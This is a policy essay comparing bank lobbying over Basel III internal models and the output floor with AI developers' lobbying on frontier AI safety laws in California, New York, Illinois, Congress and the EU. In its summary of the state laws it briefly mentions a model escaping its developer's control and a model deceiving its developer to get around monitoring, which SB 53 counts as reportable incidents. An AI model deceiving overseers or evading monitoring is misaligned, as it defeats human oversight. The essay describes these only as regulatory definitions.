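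The IIF also argued, correctly, that a lack of past defaults is a sign of low risk, but a bank cannot tell from it how low the risk is. Suppose a bank has lent to 50 large companies for ten years. If defaults are independent, it has a 78% chance of seeing none when the true PD is 0.05%, and a 29% chance when the PD is 0.25%. The IRB requires 1.6 million of capital per 100 million at the lower PD and 4 million at the higher one.

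The figures above for the cost of credit are probably too high, because investors should accept a lower return from a safer bank. Andreas Dombret, the board member responsible for banking supervision at Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, said in a speech at the London School of Economics in October 2015 that every study of the reforms' effect on the whole economy had found benefits far greater than the costs (Dombret 2015, *Shaken but not stirred?*).

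Estimates of the increase in capital differed widely. An IIF study estimated at least 46%, and 74% in the worst case. Osman (2016) asked Dombret about these figures in an interview that August, *Burden won't stay the same for all*. Dombret replied that they far exceeded what banks had reported to the Committee and the German authorities, but that the official data also pointed to a sharp rise in risk-weighted assets.

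### Dombret's change of position

Dombret had supported the future output floor in his 2015 speech, saying it "will limit the problems that have emerged with internal models". Haselmann and colleagues quote him as calling output floors "a reasonable approach", but they inserted the words "output floors" themselves. Dombret was describing the whole system of overlapping requirements, including the leverage ratio and the new liquidity rules.

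On 15 November 2016, two weeks before the Committee met in Santiago, Dombret took the opposite position. In *"The new normal" in banking* (Dombret, 2016), he said that Germany wanted to keep internal models for credit risk and did not want an output floor. He conceded that a floor could in theory stop banks from manipulating their models, but thought it would in practice weaken the link between capital and risk. He also said that the leverage ratio already dealt with misuse of models. The Committee had rejected that argument in 2014, explaining that the leverage ratio does not correct risk weights that are too low.

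Dombret's main example was mortgages. German lenders have to value property cautiously and had recorded very low losses, which their models turned into low risk weights. A floor based on international averages would take away much of that benefit. He was willing to accept the end of banks' own models for operational risk, and input floors if the Committee set them lower than it had proposed. He also asked for a cut in the IRB's regulator-set LGD from 45% to 40% and the removal of its 1.06 scaling factor. Together these changes would lower the capital requirement for an ordinary unsecured loan under the foundation IRB by 16%.

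Haselmann and colleagues attribute the reversal to Germany's largest bank, which was less likely to run short of capital without a floor. The timing allows another explanation, because between the two speeches the Committee proposed to withdraw models for some loans and collected data on what its plans would cost. Dombret cited those data and the Committee's promise not to raise overall requirements significantly. The mortgage example concerned savings banks as well as the largest bank. The speeches cannot show which consideration mattered more, because both supported the same position.

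### Stalemate and agreement

The Basel Committee failed to agree in Santiago. On 3 January 2017, its oversight body postponed the meeting that was due to approve the reforms, as the Committee announced in *Finalising Basel III reforms* (2017). Sources quoted in the Daily FT's *Approval of new Basel rules postponed after disagreement over capital* said the floor was the main obstacle. European regulators feared that the rules would reduce bank lending, on which companies in Europe depend heavily. Treasury & Risk (2017) reported that senior EU policymakers had campaigned against the floor. Regulators had already softened the draft, including the floor, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard.

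American banks had less reason to oppose the output floor. A 2010 US law already prevented models from reducing a large bank's capital requirement below the American standardised figure, so a 72.5% floor would have added little. This fits Haselmann and colleagues' finding that regulators resisted proposals that hurt their own largest banks more than foreign ones.

By April 2017 Dombret seemed to regard some kind of floor as likely. In *Basel III* (Dombret, 2017), he expected many German banks to need little or no extra capital and asked for transition periods for those the floor would affect most. On 7 December the oversight body settled the last open question by setting the floor at 72.5%.

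| Issue | March 2016 proposal | IIF's reply | December 2017 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to banks and insurers | No models | Models choose among fixed risk weights | Foundation IRB |
| Loans to companies in groups with over €50 billion of assets | No models | Models if there are enough default data, otherwise foundation IRB | Foundation IRB |
| Loans to other large companies | Foundation IRB if revenue is above €200 million | A higher threshold | Foundation IRB if revenue is above €500 million |
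| Minimum PD for companies | 0.05% | Wait for a European review of models | 0.05% |
| Output floor | 60–90% under consideration | Objected, especially to a high level | 72.5% |

Banks therefore kept the right to estimate PDs for loans that the Committee had considered impossible to model. For loans to financial institutions, the result was close to a fallback the IIF had suggested in its letter. The Committee also made both technical changes Dombret had requested for loans to companies. These matches do not show who persuaded the Committee, because several European regulators wanted the same things as the banks. The banks and their European allies failed to prevent an output floor, but they gained time to adjust to it, since it was to start at 50% in 2022 and reach 72.5% only in 2027. Analysts at ING, a Dutch bank, judged the package milder than banks had feared. In 2020 the Committee delayed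 the whole timetable by a year because of the pandemic.

### When lobbying over Basel III succeeded

The most detailed study of European lobbying on these reforms is Commain's doctoral thesis, *When Does Finance Win?* (2022), which examined 29 issues in Basel III. He compared the Committee's first proposal on each issue with the final international and European rules, and used text analysis of consultation responses to identify what each interest group wanted. He counted a change as influence only if it went in the direction the group had asked for and the group's lobbying had caused it.

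Commain then looked for combinations of conditions that successful lobbying campaigns shared. Some conditions concerned the lobbyists, such as how many groups opposed a rule, how closely they coordinated and whether businesses outside finance joined them. Others concerned the setting, including how much news coverage the subject received, how complex and new the rule was, and how firmly politicians had committed themselves to stricter regulation. He found that campaigns succeeded only when strong collective action coincided with favourable circumstances that the financial industry did not control.

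This agrees with Young's conclusion about Basel II and helps to explain why banks did not win more after 2008. The G20 governments had publicly promised to reform bank capital, and even a well-organised industry could not easily undo that promise.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU introduced the output floor at 50% in January 2025 and is raising it each year until it reaches 72.5% in 2030. The bank in the earlier example, whose modelled assets are 55% of the standardised figure, would not need more capital until the floor rises to 60% in 2027. The EU also adopted the Committee's limits on models, so banks can no longer use the advanced IRB for financial institutions or for companies with revenue above €500 million.

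Temporary relief in the EU addresses the banks' complaint about safe borrowers. Until the end of 2032, a bank calculating the floor may give an unrated company a standardised weight of 65% instead of 100% if it estimates the company's PD at 0.5% or less. Where the full floor determines the bank's capital requirement, this reduces the requirement for a loan of 100 million from 5.8 million to 3.8 million. It also makes the floor depend partly on the bank's own estimates, which the floor was meant to guard against. Member states may also allow lower weights for mortgages with a record of very low losses, much as Dombret had wanted.

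The EU has twice delayed separate new rules on trading risk, most recently to January 2027. Those rules tighten the conditions for using market-risk models. German banks are still unhappy with the output floor. A competitiveness report by their joint lobby group, GBIC (2025), listed the floor and the leverage ratio as further safety nets on top of risk-based requirements and capital buffers that the group already considered too complex.

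The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks in the United Kingdom, announced in January 2025 that it would delay the reforms by a year, to January 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans. It kept January 2030 as the date for the full 72.5% floor, and it too is retaining the IRB with the Committee's restrictions.

### The United States

In July 2023 American regulators went further than the Committee. They proposed that banks with at least $100 billion of assets stop using internal models for credit and operational risk, and use them only for market risk, under stricter conditions. The Federal Reserve estimated that these banks would need 16% more capital. Banks' trade associations campaigned against the plan, including on television. It failed because of opposition from Congress, the banking industry and some of the Federal Reserve's own governors, according to Mayer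 Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). A revised plan in 2024 would have raised requirements by 9% for the largest, globally important banks, a smaller group than the 16% estimate covered.

On 19 March 2026 the agencies made another proposal. Large banks currently have to calculate their capital requirements in two ways. Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026) explains that banks with at least $700 billion of assets would instead use a single "expanded risk-based approach". Like the agencies' earlier proposal, this would replace models for credit and operational risk with standardised methods. Smaller banks could choose to adopt it.

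Banks could still use internal models for market risk, alongside a standardised method. National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* reports that the agencies want to replace value at risk with expected shortfall, the measure Daníelsson had discussed in 2000. But the agencies left out the output floor for market risk, and Mondaq warns that other countries might respond by relaxing their own rules.

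The 2023 and 2026 proposals would both end the use of credit-risk models at the largest banks, but the 2023 proposal would have raised those banks' capital requirements, while the 2026 proposal would lower them. Only one Federal Reserve governor voted against the 2026 version. This suggests that the opposition in 2023 was more to the higher capital requirements than to the loss of the models. American banks also had less to lose from giving up models than European banks did, because the 2010 law had already removed most of the benefit of a low modelled figure.

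The advocacy group Better Markets has sued the Federal Reserve and Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, alleging that she secretly met the heads of large banks to shape the proposed capital rules. *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* (Perera, 2026) reported on 17 November that the defendants had asked the court to dismiss the case because the rules were not yet final. On 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, Bowman testified that the Federal Reserve expected to complete the rules shortly, but gave no date.

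## 2023 to 2026: what AI developers asked lawmakers for

Banks were already running internal models when they asked regulators to accept those models. Frontier AI developers also wrote their own safety frameworks before any law required one, and lawmakers later built on those frameworks. But the developers have often disagreed with one another in public, and some have asked for binding rules.

### The voluntary frameworks of 2023 and 2024

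In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits. No American law imposed any of this, and nobody had drafted the licensing system. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves under the EU's draft AI Act, in a 2022 paper that TIME magazine published in June 2023. The two positions were compatible, because Altman wanted licences only above a threshold of capability, but in Europe OpenAI was resisting duties already written into a draft law.

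In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House they would test their models before release. Anthropic published its first safety framework that September, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul agreed to publish such frameworks.

A legislator who wanted to regulate severe risks could therefore take thresholds and procedures from frameworks that the developers had written and already claimed to follow. The IIF had a similar advantage in 1997, when it argued that banks' own systems were already in use. However, banks wanted their models to replace a capital requirement that was costing them money. American law set no comparable limit on frontier models, so the frameworks gave developers no immediate relief and could only help to prevent or shape a future rule.

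### The fight over SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, with support from AI safety groups. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The early version would also have created a state agency to oversee developers and let the attorney general sue before any harm occurred.

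In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted them to drop the new agency, hold companies liable mainly after a catastrophe, and judge liability partly by the quality of a company's safety plan. Anthropic argued that safety practices were too new for the state to prescribe. In August legislators removed the agency and narrowed the power to sue before harm occurred. Wiener said he had accepted some, but not all, of Anthropic's amendments. Anthropic then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

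Wiener's statement is good evidence of influence because it comes from the lawmaker, just as the remark that the 1995 Basel proposal responded to the industry's request came from the Basel Committee itself. The change also weakened the bill in an important way, because a developer's safety plan might not get a real test until the disaster it was supposed to prevent. A bank's VaR model gets a new test every trading day, so a supervisor can penalise a bad one before the bank fails.

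OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 even after it was amended. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier safety and that a state law could drive talent out of California. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Investors, academics and members of Congress had also opposed it, so the developers' letters alone cannot explain the veto.

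### Transparency rules and the EU code

OpenAI made its clearest request for relief in March 2025, when it proposed to the White House that developers who worked voluntarily with the federal government be exempt from the many state AI bills then under discussion. Republicans in Congress tried to go further with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the moratorium in the *New York Times*, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

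Six days later, Anthropic proposed a transparency law that would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a summary of their test results, and would make it illegal to lie about compliance. Each developer would still choose most of its own thresholds and safeguards.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, took a similar approach and drew on a report by experts whom Newsom had convened after the veto. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, and Newsom signed it at the end of that month. An earlier version would eventually have required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the bill's weakening to lobbying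 by the technology industry.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and roughly a thousand companies, researchers and other groups took part. The code's safety chapter also relies on frameworks that developers write. Signing was voluntary, and companies split over it differently than they had over SB 1047.

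| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | EU code of practice (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then gave cautious support | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | Signed, with reservations |
| Meta | Opposed | Refused |
| xAI | Its founder, Elon Musk, supported the bill | Signed only the safety chapter |

Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. It had also been the developer most exposed to SB 1047 because it let anyone download its models, and it feared liability for what other people did with them. Large banks similarly disagreed most over rules that would affect them unequally.

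CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest bills failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Developers' influence could explain this pattern, but so could cautious legislators' preference for duties that companies had already shown they could carry out.

### The federal proposals of summer 2026

Three proposals for a national law appeared within nine days in June 2026. OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June, in the week that Altman met congressional leaders, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Anthropic released its proposal on 10 June.

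The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. It would also have preempted, or overridden, state laws on the development of AI models for three years. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites lawyers who thought the draft's rules for frontier models drew on laws in California, New York and Illinois. The developers' own practices had thus passed into state law and from there into a federal draft, without developers having to write it themselves.

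Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, criticised the preemption clause. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also criticised it, telling Roll Call that the clause turned the states' minimum standards into "a federal ceiling" (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers warned that the industry would use the clause to challenge state laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

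Opponents were much better organised than the critics of Basel II had been, and they objected while the text was still a draft. Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising their safety provisions and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *What They're Saying*, a press release from Trahan's office, says the two narrowed the preemption clause in response to feedback. It quotes praise for the new bill from people at nine organisations, most of which work on AI safety or policy and none of which is an AI developer. The list covers only public support, so developers may still have advised on the bill in private.

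The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that increase with a company's size:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks.
- Companies that also have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo a yearly audit.
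- Those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion must also hire a licensed outside body to assess continually whether their safeguards are adequate.

A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which would leave developers less discretion than a purely framework-based law. The standard for the outside assessment is looser, because safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the summary doesn't include a method for comparing the two.

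### What Anthropic asked for in June

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) argued that "self-assessment is not enough". Its proposals would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Every six months they would publish a report on the remaining risk, and an outside evaluator would review the report and publish its findings.

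Anthropic acknowledged that developers might choose the most lenient evaluator. It suggested that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and that an industry fund could pay the evaluators. No bank association in the record of the Basel II negotiations asked for such a check on its members.

Anthropic was less definite about who should be able to stop a dangerous model. Its options ranged from an agency that could fine developers and prohibit new releases to one that would have to sue them. It also suggested that the agency might be allowed to act only on specified violations, not on its own assessment of risk. These included a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, and a finding by the developer or evaluator that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

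On preemption, Anthropic wanted states to keep their powers unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, Anthropic wanted federal law to displace state law only on the subjects it covered, and did not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits under state law.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In the autumn, Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill. Politico obtained it, and Business Today summarised Politico's report. The draft would require safety frameworks, reports on new models, whistleblower protections and regular assessment by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to report it to the department within 72 hours. The draft's provisions on halting a model were narrower than those of the FRONTIER Act and than most of the options Anthropic had listed in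 June.

| | Anthropic's framework (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft bill (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could halt a model | An agency or a court, depending on the option | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asked |
| Grounds | Specified violations, including a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people |
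| Outside evaluators | Public or pooled funding suggested | The largest developers hire a licensed body | Developers may pay them directly if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| State laws displaced | Only if federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | New duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting |

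Under the draft bill, the danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Automated AI research, the fourth danger in the June framework, would not be enough by itself.

The main difference between the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft is whether a model keeps running during a dispute. Both use the same numbers for deaths and damage, following California law. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. The developer could then demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a judge first, and even a short delay could matter if the danger were imminent.

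Anthropic had reasons besides profit to distrust the Commerce Department. On 12 June, two days after the company published its framework, the department required it to restrict its models, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic was already suing the government over a separate Pentagon designation. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes export controls that forced the company to withdraw a model from public use. The Institute for Law & AI, which is not a developer, also objected to the use of legally doubtful powers without due process for the company. A requirement to go to court would protect developers from a vindictive official as well as from a justified order.

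The draft is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's position on preemption. In June the company said Congress should not displace state law unless the federal law matched the framework's strongest measures, including an agency that could itself prohibit releases. The reported draft would displace state rules without creating that power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the draft as early and private, so its terms may change.

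Of the episodes since 2023, this one most resembles the work of the IIF groups that helped draft Basel II. Anthropic wrote legal text about its own supervision and shared it privately with the people who would decide, while state governments and safety groups had no chance to comment. But the IIF reached regulators before they had a detailed proposal, whereas Anthropic's text had to compete with a bill that Congress had already published and that gave the government more power.

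### The accord, the Senate draft and the new preemption clause

By then OpenAI had moved closer to Anthropic's position. On 9 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules, 18 months after it had proposed a voluntary partnership. Yet on 29 September both companies joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a voluntary agreement with President Donald Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord has no legal force, whereas a bank that wanted to use the IRB needed approval from a supervisor, who could refuse it.

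Meanwhile, Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (a Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had not settled how much power the government should have, and there was a dispute over who would run the safety tests.

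In October the news service Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report by Punchbowl, a political news outlet, that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold. If the report is right, one developer could delay a bipartisan bill, which would be stronger evidence of influence than any of the letters. But the report relies on unnamed sources, and Newsquawk's item does not include Anthropic's objections. The company might have wanted a weaker bill, or a stronger one in exchange for preemption.

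On 19 November Trahan announced a different preemption clause for the FRONTIER Act. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas, even if the state's rules were stricter than the federal ones. The new version uses "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law was more protective, which the outline does not specify.

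This change would remove much of the relief that the industry wanted from a national law, because developers would still have to comply with the strictest state's law, which might soon be California's. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), Newsom released recommendations on 18 November under which the state would set baseline safety standards itself and could order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. A federal floor would leave such a law in place, whereas the July clause might have blocked much of it.

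None of these federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. She had released an outline but no full text. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

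Some members of Congress want to go much further than any developer has asked. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new agency exists.

### Trade groups, lobbying and elections

The broadest demands for preemption have come from trade groups. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large technology companies, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. Nearly all of the claimed saving therefore depends on how much state laws slow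 adoption, which is disputed.

CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, made a more modest case at a debate on 1 December. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He wanted consistent rules across the country, because conflicting ones would cost small businesses most. ACB, the American association of small banks, made a similar complaint about the cost of Basel II, but it was speaking for its own members, while Schruers represented much larger companies than the small businesses he cited.

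xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law. Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed important testing requirements. In February 2026 the White House, acting on its own, told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill on safety plans and incident reports, and the bill died in the Senate. Leaving out the administration's own views would exaggerate the developers' influence.

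Federal disclosures show that OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024, though on many subjects besides AI. Election spending soon far exceeded the two AI companies' lobbying. In August 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Leading the Future, a new group of political committees, was starting with more than $100 million. The group opposes strict state rules, and its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and, in a personal capacity, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

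These donations have no counterpart in the Basel II negotiations, because the regulators who wrote those rules did not stand for election. It is also difficult to speak of a single industry position, since leading AI companies and their executives are funding opposing campaigns.

### How influence might work without a lobbyist

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), asking how companies might capture American regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or steering attention towards some problems and solutions and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned managing information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others.

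Agenda-setting resembles Lall's argument that whoever reaches regulators first sets the direction of the rules. The safety frameworks could have this effect even if nobody intended it, because people debating how to enforce a company's framework have already assumed that the company will write it. But the interviews record what experts believed when few AI laws existed. They do not compare companies' requests with legislative outcomes, as the studies of Basel II did.

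*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that safety practices can work against regulation. When a company develops evaluations and alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as intended), it can direct regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. The argument fits OpenAI's 2025 proposal to exchange voluntary cooperation for relief from state laws. It fits Anthropic's June framework less well, since that framework would make testing compulsory and give outsiders the right to publish their disagreement. An evaluation can also reveal a danger that a regulator would otherwise miss, so its effect depends on who controls the test and what happens after a bad result.

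The developers' main reply is that they have asked for duties that no law imposed on them. No American law required licences when Altman proposed them in 2023, or transparency when Anthropic proposed making it mandatory in July 2025. In June 2026 Anthropic called for the government to go "beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation" (Quartz, 2026). Large banks, by contrast, mostly asked for a lower requirement than the one they already faced.

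This is a good answer to the claim that developers simply want to avoid regulation, but it is less convincing for the October draft. By the time Anthropic wrote that draft, several states had passed frontier safety laws, and the FRONTIER Act, already before the House, would have let the Commerce Department halt a model without first going to court. The draft would add duties compared with having no law, but it would make a dangerous model harder to stop than the House bill would.

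## What AI laws require, compared with the approval of a bank's model

Three American states and the European Union had already passed laws for frontier AI developers when Congress was debating its bills. None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before it uses or releases a model, whereas a bank needs its supervisor's permission to use the IRB approach.

### The state laws

| Law | Main coverage | Start | Maximum penalty |
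|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with annual revenue above $500 million | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same revenue threshold, for models with a link to New York | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same thresholds as California | January 2027, with the framework and audit from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

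California's law took effect first, on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply at those thresholds, and the security of unreleased models. The law does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough.

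A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

A large developer must publish a report on each new model that summarises its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It can publish the report on the day of release, so the state has no time to object beforehand. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves)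 counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. A developer can face it for breaking its own framework as well as for failing to publish or report. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than half an hour.

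New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe its provisions on internal use as nearly identical to California's. New York allows 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, but has no equivalent of California's protections for whistleblowers. It also requires large developers to register with an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks. The office can use registration to identify the companies the law covers, but developers can register without showing that their models are safe.

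Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring a yearly outside audit. The auditor must assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit report must explain each failure and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must send a copy to the state and publish a redacted version. The law firm Cooley sees this as a move from disclosure to independent verification (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

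The audit verifies compliance rather than safety. Under the Illinois framework, as under California's, developers set their own thresholds. If a developer sets a threshold too high but applies it faithfully, the auditor could find full compliance. A bank supervisor, by contrast, has to judge both whether the bank followed its own procedures and whether its estimates are reasonably accurate.

Yearly audits may also be too infrequent for this industry. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that a major model appears roughly every 110 days, so about three could come out between audits. They argue that findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways around its safeguards. Findings about governance, such as who can stop a release, last longer. An annual audit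 is therefore better suited to checking a company's procedures than the safety of its latest model.

### California's rules for auditors

The audits that legislators removed from SB 53 would have started in 2030, to give the AI auditing industry time to develop, according to *SB 53*, a document from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In September 2026, California passed two laws about AI auditors.

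The text of one bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the agency recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The auditors may charge the companies they assess, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. When writing the criteria, the agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers do not have to hire an auditor, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the scheme voluntary.

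The other law sets up a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of compliance with state AI law must register, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor must have no financial or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Earlier drafts would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. In the final version, the specific ban on seeking or accepting a job covers only the period of the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the developer later could still have a reason to be lenient.

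### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

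A developer that signs the EU's code of practice sets its own risk tiers and its own criteria for acceptable risk. It agrees not to go ahead with a model that fails those criteria until it has reduced the risk. The code also generally calls for independent outside tests of a model, with exceptions such as when the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

The code largely leaves companies to check their own overall risk management. According to Gomez and colleagues, signatories must decide who will assess these processes and report the results to the board, but they need not use an outside auditor. Developers already paid outside groups to test for particular dangers, such as a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, but in December 2025 there was little evidence that anyone independent was checking whether developers followed their frameworks.

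The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these developers since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents and test a model itself or through appointed experts. It can require the developer to correct a breach, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also require safeguards if its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion of revenue, the maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times California's penalty for a single violation.

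### Approval and publication compared

| | A bank using the IRB | A developer under the state laws | A developer under the EU Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the acceptable level of risk? | The regulator, through the capital formula | The developer | The developer, subject to a legal duty to reduce systemic risk |
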